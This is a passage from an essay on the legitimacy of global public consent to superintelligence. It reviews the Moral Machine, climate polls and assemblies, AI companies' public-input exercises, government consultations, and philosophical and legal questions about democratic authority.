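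The Moral Machine team replied that "treat equally" is a flattering description of an option that could also be worded as killing children and old people indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used a less flattering wording in a follow-up, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, although 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. Both sides therefore have evidence that the options offered affect the result, as they would on the invented ballot about superintelligence. Still, large majorities chose equal treatment on most personal features under either wording, which supports Bigman and Gray's main finding.

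According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. Other researchers soon used the answers to make decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes how they built a mathematical model of each of 1.3 million visitors, an early form of digital stand-in, and combined the models to choose outcomes in new dilemmas.

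*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper on collective consent, still uses the data. One of its experiments treats each country as a single voter, represented by 24 numbers estimated from the answers of website visitors from that country, and uses these voters to compare 100 randomly generated policies. This is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, and nobody claims that it authorises any real car. But someone who played with the website in 2016 would probably be surprised that her answers still count towards her country's "vote" ten years later.

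The dilemmas were also simpler than any real decision. Visitors knew exactly who would die in each case, but a car's sensors can misidentify a child as an adult, and its software can wrongly predict whether a crash will kill anyone.

Germany's parliament regulated self-driving cars in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the law gives the highest priority to protecting human life but forbids weighing lives by characteristics such as age or sex. Visitors to the Moral Machine shared that priority, but they also strongly preferred saving the young, which conflicts with the ban. An expert commission had recommended both rules in 2017, before the Moral Machine's results came out. If Bigman and Gray are right, the commission may have been closer to public opinion than those results were.

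### A UN poll and a global assembly

The United Nations Development Programme has run two large international polls on climate change. The first Peoples' Climate Vote, published in 2021, reached 1.2 million people in 50 countries, mostly through advertisements in mobile games. For the second, in 2024, the programme worked with the University of Oxford and the survey company GeoPoll, which called randomly generated phone numbers. This poll had only 73,765 respondents, but they spoke 87 languages and came from 77 countries with 87% of the world's population. More than a tenth had never been to school, and few people like them would have found the Moral Machine.

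Eighty per cent of respondents wanted their governments to do more about climate change, and 72% wanted their country to move quickly from fossil fuels to clean energy. The poll surveyed an average of about 960 people per country, so the national results were typically accurate to within three or four percentage points. A similar poll would probably be the cheapest way to find out what people around the world think about AI.

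Despite its name, the Peoples' Climate Vote was an opinion poll, and no government had promised to act on its results. In the poll, 72% of people supported a quick transition away from fossil fuels, but countries at the COP30 climate conference in November 2025 failed to agree on a plan for moving away from them. This doesn't prove that they ignored the poll, since supporting a quick transition in a phone call is easier than paying for one.

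The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis asked far fewer people and gave them far more time. A computer picked 100 places at random, favouring densely populated areas. Local organisations found several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 people who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and other characteristics. They came from about 50 countries and spent 68 hours in online meetings over 11 weeks. At COP26 in Glasgow they presented a declaration that called, among other things, for the costs of cutting emissions to be shared fairly.

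In a 2023 evaluation, Nicole Curato and colleagues found that people with very different backgrounds could deliberate together, but not on equal terms. The assembly worked mainly in English. Speakers had to pause for translators, who did not always have time to convey stories and context, and some learning materials never reached members in their own languages. The agenda also focused more on cutting emissions than on adapting to a hotter climate, which may have suited richer members better. An assembly on superintelligence could have the same problem if its briefing focused on extinction while members from poor countries worried more about being left out of the benefits.

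The governments in Glasgow did not have to answer the declaration, and the assembly had little visible effect on the negotiations. It had only 100 members, one for every 79 million people, so most countries had none. Its main legacy is the permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, which grew out of it.

### What AI companies did with public input

The AI companies had an advantage over the Global Assembly because they could act on the answers themselves. OpenAI gave $100,000 to each of the ten teams in its 2023 Democratic Inputs programme. One team developed the generative social choice method and ran its pilot on chatbots. Teams found that people's views changed often and that participants were hard to recruit across the digital divide. In January 2024 OpenAI said it would create a team to turn public input into guidance for its models.

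The results of that work appeared in August 2025. OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank several possible replies to the same difficult request and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, OpenAI made some changes, postponed others and rejected a few, including a proposal to allow political material tailored to particular groups. Participants had to understand English, which excluded most of the world. OpenAI made the final decision, as Facebook had after its users voted, but it explained which suggestions it had rejected.

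In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals using Polis. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Researchers removed duplicates and rewrote the popular statements as a "public constitution". About half of its content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people.

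Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social categories in a standard test. A question in such a test might describe a grandfather and a grandson using a phone app, then ask which of them found it difficult, even though the text doesn't say. The experiment shows that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. It is weaker evidence that the public writes better rules, because the researchers made many choices while turning votes into training data, and different choices might have changed the results.

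In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, a small effect on a product that millions of people used. But as Landemore complains in her appeal to the companies, a small team wrote Claude's new constitution in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself but without a public process.

In Anthropic's largest consultation, over one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages how they used AI and what they hoped for. It did not ask them to write rules. Many hoped to do better work, and unreliability was among their most common worries. The interviews covered about one person in 100,000 worldwide. Because they included only Claude users, they could not reach people who avoid AI or cannot get it where they live, who may be the most likely to vote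 no on the invented ballot.

Meta's Community Forums included more discussion between people. In 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in the virtual reality spaces Meta was then building. Participants read balanced briefing material, met online in small groups and questioned experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the researchers could see how discussion had changed their views. Two later forums, in 2023 and 2024, each asked more than 1,000 people about generative AI. Participants in the 2023 forum generally accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

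These forums are good evidence that thousands of people in many countries can discuss technology at once. Their effect on Meta's decisions is much harder to show, because the company had not said in advance what it would do with the answers. In 2025 Meta joined several other companies in a Stanford forum about AI agents, but it has not created the standing institution that Landemore wants.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues come closer to a regular survey. Since 2024, the project has surveyed about 1,000 people at a time, from dozens of countries, on subjects such as trust in chatbots and emotional attachment to them. Participants answer in their own words and rate other people's answers. In 2025, participants tended to trust their chatbots more than the companies that made them. Repeated surveys can show how opinion changes, which a single referendum cannot. However,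 the project recruits its participants online, and no company has to act on what they say.

Participants in all these exercises answered questions about how AI should behave or what they wanted from it, but not about whether the company should build its next system. Facebook's 2009 exception for product launches has therefore continued in practice.

### Comments on AI in three countries

Governments could in principle do more than companies, since they can turn an answer into law. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines how the United States, Australia and Colombia invited comments on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. All three posted the invitation on official websites and let anyone reply.

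| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Responsible AI | National AI roadmap |
| Time to reply | Five weeks | Nine weeks | Nine days |
| Comments | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Comments per million people | 1 | 19 | 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36%) | Academics (57.5%) |

Officials did little to reach people who were not already following the subject. The US notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent had trouble finding it.

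Australia's government tried harder, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller round tables besides accepting written comments. The consultation coincided with the report of an inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme in which an automated system had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more willing to comment. If so, public interest may depend as much on recent harm as on how well a government invites comment, which would be worrying for a decision that people need to make before anything has gone wrong.

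Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The ministry said citizens had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the draft's structure and content had not changed. US officials said they had listened, but they did not explain how the comments affected their report. Australia published a response that discussed particular submissions, and it set up a temporary group of experts, as some commenters had requested.

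Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems fair to Colombia and the United States but a little harsh on Australia, which did at least one thing people had asked for and explained why. Their broader complaint is justified, though, because a government that hears from one person in a million learns only what a few interested people think.

### Were the largest exercises the least binding?

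| Exercise | People who took part | Resemblance to the population | Deliberation | Binding effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, 2016–17 | 2.3 million | Poor | None | None |
| Facebook, December 2012 | 668,872 | Poor | Public comments, many of them copied | Only above 30% turnout, so none |
| Anthropic interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 | Claude users only | With an AI, not other people | None |
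| Peoples' Climate Vote, 2024 | 73,765 | Good in 77 countries | None | None |
| Meta forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | Fairly good in 32 countries | Small groups with briefings | None |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 | Limited to people who understood English | None | None, but OpenAI made some changes |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | Fairly good for US adults | Voting on one another's proposals | None, but Anthropic adopted one principle |
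| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 each time | Online participants from dozens of countries | Rating one another's answers | None |
| Comments in three countries, 2023–24 | 73 to 510 | Poor | Some meetings in Australia | None, but Australia adopted one suggestion |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | Good, for so small a group | 68 hours | None |

None of the exercises, large or small, ended up binding anyone. Only Facebook's votes could have, and they were among the largest. The clearest changes followed exercises with about 1,000 people or fewer, but probably not because of their size. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Australian government had asked about things they could easily change, and they chose which suggestions to accept.

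Size was more clearly associated with a lack of discussion. Visitors to the Moral Machine needed only a few minutes, while members of the Global Assembly each gave 68 hours. Most of the local votes on data centres in November 2026 had legal force, but they were held town by town, under laws that already set out what would follow a no vote.

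## Would the result be legitimate, and who would have to obey it?

A developer has to obey a town's vote on a data centre because state law makes the vote binding. No such law would back a worldwide vote on superintelligence, so a company that disliked the result could reasonably ask why it should obey.

A result is legitimate if people ought to obey it, and it has perceived legitimacy if they believe they ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) treats the first as a moral question and the second as a descriptive one. If a government falsified the count and nobody found out, people would believe they ought to obey the result when they had no duty to. A fair result could also lack perceived legitimacy, for example because leaders on the losing side called it a fraud.

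People could reject the authority of an AI system even if it worked perfectly. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that social media companies gave billions of people new ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over who had put them in charge of public speech.

If the world voted no, the few organisations able to build superintelligence would have to give it up. A yes vote would not require anyone to build it, but everyone outside those organisations would have to put up with the risk, including billions who had voted against it.

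The vote has authority, and is more than good advice, only if it gives a company a new reason to stop, even when its managers honestly think the voters are wrong. A company that knew its machine would probably kill people ought to stop whether or not anyone had voted, so that reason does not come from the vote. Governments do not always have this kind of authority. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* discusses "authority gaps", laws that a state enforces but that its subjects have no moral duty to obey, and suggests that democracies may have fewer of them.

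### Fairness, good decisions and shared reasons

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases the authority of democracy on what he calls public equality. Because people disagree about justice and are biased towards their own interests, a society can treat them as equals in a way they can all see only by giving each an equal say. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he gives this as the reason democracy is valuable in itself, whatever it decides. In his view, someone who defies a fair vote puts their judgement above everyone else's.

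A poorly understood vote could largely meet this standard, because people can have an equal say without knowing much. But some voters would understand less than others. A farmer who had seen only a badly translated leaflet would have the same vote as a lobbyist who had helped write the question, but much less influence. The organisers would therefore need to focus most of their effort on the people who knew least.

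In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that all reasonable people could accept. He thinks fairness alone is not enough, since tossing a coin is fair too. A decision can be wrong and still have authority, so a jailer should not release a prisoner just because he privately disagrees with the jury.

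Democracies have some record of doing better than chance. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. But those democracies had repeated elections and opposition parties, so their record tells us little about a single vote on an unfamiliar machine. Since nobody can show that voters would judge superintelligence better than chance, the ballot probably fails Estlund's test. It might pass if voters only had to judge something more familiar, such as whether the inspectors were independent.

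Estlund also argues that authority can bind people who never agreed to it. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses to take orders from her, but he is under her authority anyway because it is wrong to refuse. Estlund calls this normative consent. It might explain why a company would have to respect a worldwide no vote, since refusing to join an effort to prevent a disaster could be wrong in the same way. The case for having to respect a yes vote is much weaker, because refusing to let strangers expose you to a new danger isn't obviously wrong.

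A third account requires reasons as well as votes. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, explains that under the ideal of deliberative democracy, citizens owe one another reasons for the laws they impose, and everyone must be able to reasonably accept those reasons. Anyone can weigh "it could cure diseases" as a reason, but not "it would let my country dominate yours." A poorly understood vote does worst on this account because a secret ballot records no reasons, and voters who do not understand the question can hardly explain their answer to the people who lost.

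### Is following an assembly blind deference?

The members of a consent assembly would have time to understand the question and could publish their reasons. Even so, Lafont argues that giving such a body the final decision would make a political system less democratic, because everyone else would have to obey decisions they had no reason to expect to agree with. She calls this blind deference.

She thinks the two usual defences of assemblies undermine each other. One is that an assembly decides well, but a panel of experts might decide better still, and the organisers could improve the assembly by removing biased members, as courts do with jurors. The other is that its members resemble the public, but they resemble it less as they learn things the public does not know. An assembly that mirrors a divided public will also be divided. People who share Oxfam's values can sensibly follow its advice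 on poverty, but they cannot tell in advance whether an assembly's majority will share their values.

A Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue, gives both sides some support. In a Japanese one on pensions in 2011, support for individual investment accounts fell from 69% to 29%, so at least 40 of every 69 supporters, or 58%, must have changed their minds. A supporter who had stayed at home had some evidence that she would have changed hers too, so she would not have been following the sample completely blindly. She could also find out the main reason for the shift, which was that people did not want to carry the investment risk themselves. But if she was rich enough to bear that risk, she might well have been among the supporters who kept their view. And if she studied the reasons and found them convincing, she would, as Lafont points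 out, be trusting her own judgment rather than the sample's.

Some defenders of assemblies suggest that voters defer selectively, following a recommendation that matches their own leaning and looking into the reasons if it doesn't or if the assembly split narrowly, say 52 to 48. This seems sensible when voters still make the final decision. Lafont worries that people who follow the assembly without thinking could turn 65% support into 80%, making the opposition look much weaker than it is.

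She would rather assemblies start public arguments than end them. Her example is the death penalty, which most Europeans reject so firmly that a politician could not easily bring it back, even after a shocking murder. If an assembly banned superintelligence and the public never learned why, the ban might not survive the news that a rival country was close to building it.

The objection applies only partly to a mass vote in which people follow cues. A voter who follows an organisation because it shares her values is not deferring blindly, even if she knows little about AI, but one who follows whichever chatbot came with her phone is much closer to choosing at random. People who lose the vote have a stronger complaint, because they have no more reason to expect a majority of strangers to agree with them than a majority of an assembly. Normally they can keep arguing and try to win the next vote,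 and Lafont's defence of democracy relies heavily on that. If a yes vote led to a machine that nobody could switch off, there would be no next vote, and the losers would be in much the same position as people left out of an assembly.

### A majority without a shared reason

A majority can agree on an answer without agreeing on any reason for it, so if the losers ask for at least an explanation, the majority may have no shared one to give. Suppose the voters form three equal groups, and everyone thinks the world should allow superintelligence only if it would be both beneficial and controllable.

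| Group | Is it beneficial? | Is it controllable? | Should the world allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority view | Yes, by two to one | Yes, by two to one | No, by two to one |

The electorate as a whole contradicts itself even though each group is consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining people's judgements can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all voters alike, treats all propositions alike and must answer every question.

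Group A could fairly ask why it had lost. Two-thirds of voters had rejected the claim that superintelligence was useless, and two-thirds had rejected the claim that it was uncontrollable, so nobody could give its members either claim as the public's reason. The only explanation would be that two-thirds had voted no. That may satisfy Christiano, but Lafont thinks citizens owe one another a different kind of reason.

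The organisers could instead hold separate votes on the two claims and draw the conclusion themselves. Both claims would pass, so building would go ahead even though two-thirds of voters opposed it. The invented ballot could have a similar effect, because it lets the inspectors decide whether a machine is controllable. Group B might vote yes, expecting the inspectors to refuse, and yes would then win by two to one. If the inspectors approved a machine, groups B and C would object to building it.

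A missing reason matters less if the electorate is refusing consent. If one person turns down an experiment because it is dangerous and another turns it down because it is pointless, both have refused, and the researcher cannot treat their combined answers as consent.

### Who writes the question?

In this example, whoever decided whether to ask one question or two would also decide the result. Equal votes therefore don't give people an equal say if somebody else writes the question.

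Even the order of the options can matter. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Respondents picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time, although the contents of each were random. Appearing first instead of second raised a proposal's chances by nearly 12 percentage points, about as much as aiming for safety instead of innovation. In a real referendum, organisers could cancel this effect by varying the order of the options across ballot papers.

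Wording is harder to correct, but organisers can test it. In 2015 Britain's Electoral Commission examined a draft referendum question that asked only whether the country should "remain" in the European Union. The commission was concerned that the wording favoured staying and recommended adding "leave". Parliament accepted the change. For a worldwide vote, an assembly chosen by lot could draft several versions and test them in many languages. This would be a good use of an assembly even on Lafont's view, because voters would still make the decision.

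The organisers would also choose the default, and they should have to defend that choice publicly before the vote, when nobody yet knows which side it will help.

### What a majority may not decide

Christiano argues that if people should have equal votes because they are equals, a majority has no authority to use its votes to make some of them inferior. Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, notes that Christiano derives freedom of conscience, association and private pursuits from the same principle of equality as the democratic process. Christiano also includes an economic minimum.

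These limits would apply whether people voted yes or no. A no vote could not justify unlimited searches of everyone's private computers, a danger the mayor of Bloomington raised about her city's ban. A yes vote that let one company gain permanent power over everybody would destroy the equality that gave the vote its authority. Germany's constitution similarly bars any majority in parliament, however large, from abolishing its basic principles of democracy and human dignity.

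The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments on people without their free consent, and does not let governments suspend this rule even in an emergency. Its drafters were thinking of abuses like the Nazi experiments, so a court probably would not apply it to the release of an AI system. The moral point is still relevant, because seven billion people could not rightly vote to test a dangerous drug on the other billion. Majorities do impose small risks on everyone, for instance by allowing cars. But it is hard to see how they could have the right to risk a minority's lives when nobody knows how large the risk is.

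People too young to vote raise a similar problem. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He worked out from mortality tables that laws should expire after 19 years, by which time most of the adults who had made them would be dead. Today's electorate would change more slowly, but over 18 years about 2.4 billion children would become adults and roughly a billion of today's 5.6 billion adults would die. About a third of the new electorate of 7 billion would never have voted on superintelligence. They could repeal a ban if they disagreed with it, but it might be too late to reverse a decision to allow superintelligence.

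### The case against democratising AI

Some philosophers doubt that the public should have a larger role in decisions about AI at all. "Democratising AI" is an ambiguous phrase. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish wider access to AI, wider participation in developing it, shared profits and shared control over its governance. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, is concerned with governance, and opposes involving more people more deeply in more decisions. He makes five objections:

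- **It has weak grounds.** Institutions need democratic legitimacy if they coerce people, pervasively affect their lives or organise social cooperation, as states do. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these by itself.
- **It is redundant.** Existing institutions already govern much of what AI does.
- **It uses a lot of resources.** The burdens of participation can create new injustices.
- **It is morally short-sighted.** Popular participation can overlook important problems and create others.
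- **It is the wrong remedy.** More participation does not properly address the injustices that lead people to call for it.

These objections are strong against a public vote on training data or software design, which Himmelreich would leave to specialists. They are much weaker against the invented ballot, because few decisions would affect people's lives more pervasively, and existing institutions give most of those affected no vote on it. The objection about resources still matters, because the $400 billion needed to brief everyone for ten hours could pay for a great many vaccines.

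Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic. For superintelligence, that means focusing less on the ballot and more on who appoints the inspectors, who can dismiss them, and whether they publish their reasons. This is good advice even for people who want a referendum, because a yes vote would leave the most important judgement to the inspectors.

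Himmelreich's critics need to explain why the public should decide even if experts would decide better. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) sets out four claims that a defence of letting the public decide must establish if it rests on preventing illegitimate coercion: the rules built into an AI system can coerce people, this coercion would be unjustified, a democratic process could justify it, and rule by experts could not. The coercers would be the people who chose the rules, with AI as their instrument. The fourth claim looks the hardest to prove. One reason to prefer democracy, which Donahue offers in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, is that rule by experts would deny peoples the chance of a collective moral achievement. That loss is real, but it would be small if the experts were much better at keeping people alive.

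Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers can treat the people affected by AI as equals only by listening to them. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among a group. Participants thought the division was fairer when they could discuss and change it, even though 80% of groups left it as it was. Participants may have valued being heard, or, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, they may have realised that there was no better division. A worldwide ballot would give people less of a voice than those groups had, because voters could not explain their choices or negotiate on a ballot paper.

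Zimmermann, in *How to really democratize AI*, accepts that democracies often decide badly but thinks corporate boards and technology elites would be worse. The comparison with boards is persuasive when a company would profit from a yes vote, but it does not rule out giving the decision to an independent panel of experts. Zimmermann also argues that the public can set the direction of AI without everyone becoming an expert, with journalists and activists helping to explain the choices. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, answer eight sceptical arguments but allow that democratisation may have drawbacks.

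### What legal force would the result have?

A worldwide "no" vote would not by itself place any new legal duty on a company in California. States mostly take on international obligations by agreeing to them, and no international body can bind them by popular vote. The UN General Assembly can generally only make recommendations to governments. The Security Council can impose duties on every member state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

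A vote by one group also cannot bind others who never agreed to follow it. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the bailout terms that the country's creditors had offered. The creditors did not have to improve their offer, and about a week later the Greek government accepted terms that were at least as harsh.

The result of a worldwide vote could gain force in four ways:

| Source of force | Who would have to comply | Main weakness |
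|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it | States can stay out or withdraw |
| National law | People and companies within the country's jurisdiction | A later legislature can repeal it |
| Company commitment | The company, if somebody can enforce its promise | The company usually writes the terms |
| Reputation | Nobody, legally | It has least effect on those with the most to gain |

Ideally, states would sign a treaty before the vote, promising to follow the result. Joining would still depend on national politics. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators could block ratification. States can also leave a treaty after joining. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

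Countries could act faster through national law. Before Britain's 2011 referendum on its voting system, Parliament passed a law that required ministers to introduce the new system if voters approved it. The law for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union had no such requirement, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed another act of Parliament to begin leaving. A country could copy the 2011 model by passing a ban on building superintelligence that would take effect automatically if voters worldwide rejected building it. If the few countries with the most advanced chips and data centres did this, they could stop most attempts, even without a treaty that covered every country.

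A company could promise to obey the result, but Facebook's votes showed that such a promise may mean little when the company sets the quorum. Abiri makes a broader criticism, using the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board's procedures can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta having so much power over public speech. An AI company's promise would be more convincing if a regulator made it a condition of the company's licence. Reputation would be the weakest means of enforcement, although Landemore hopes it can work for her AI constitution as it has for the human-rights declaration.

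### Which arrangements do people prefer?

Governments would find it easier to join a treaty if their citizens wanted international rules. Some of the best evidence on whether citizens do comes from Lundgren and Tallberg, who surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

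People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points each. Support for regulation in general was high, averaging 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries agreed less about who should regulate, and at what level:

| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
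|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

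The samples came from online panels, which reached few people with little education. To make up for this, the weighting in India counted some respondents 17 times as much as the average respondent. About two-fifths of all respondents also failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and obey rules that match their preferences. That is plausible, but their experiment measured which rules people liked, not whether they would obey rules they disliked. It also did not include a referendum or a citizens' assembly as a way of making the rules, so it cannot show whether people would accept the result of a worldwide vote that went against them.

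The findings for China and the United States are discouraging for anyone who wants a treaty on superintelligence, which could hardly work without both countries.
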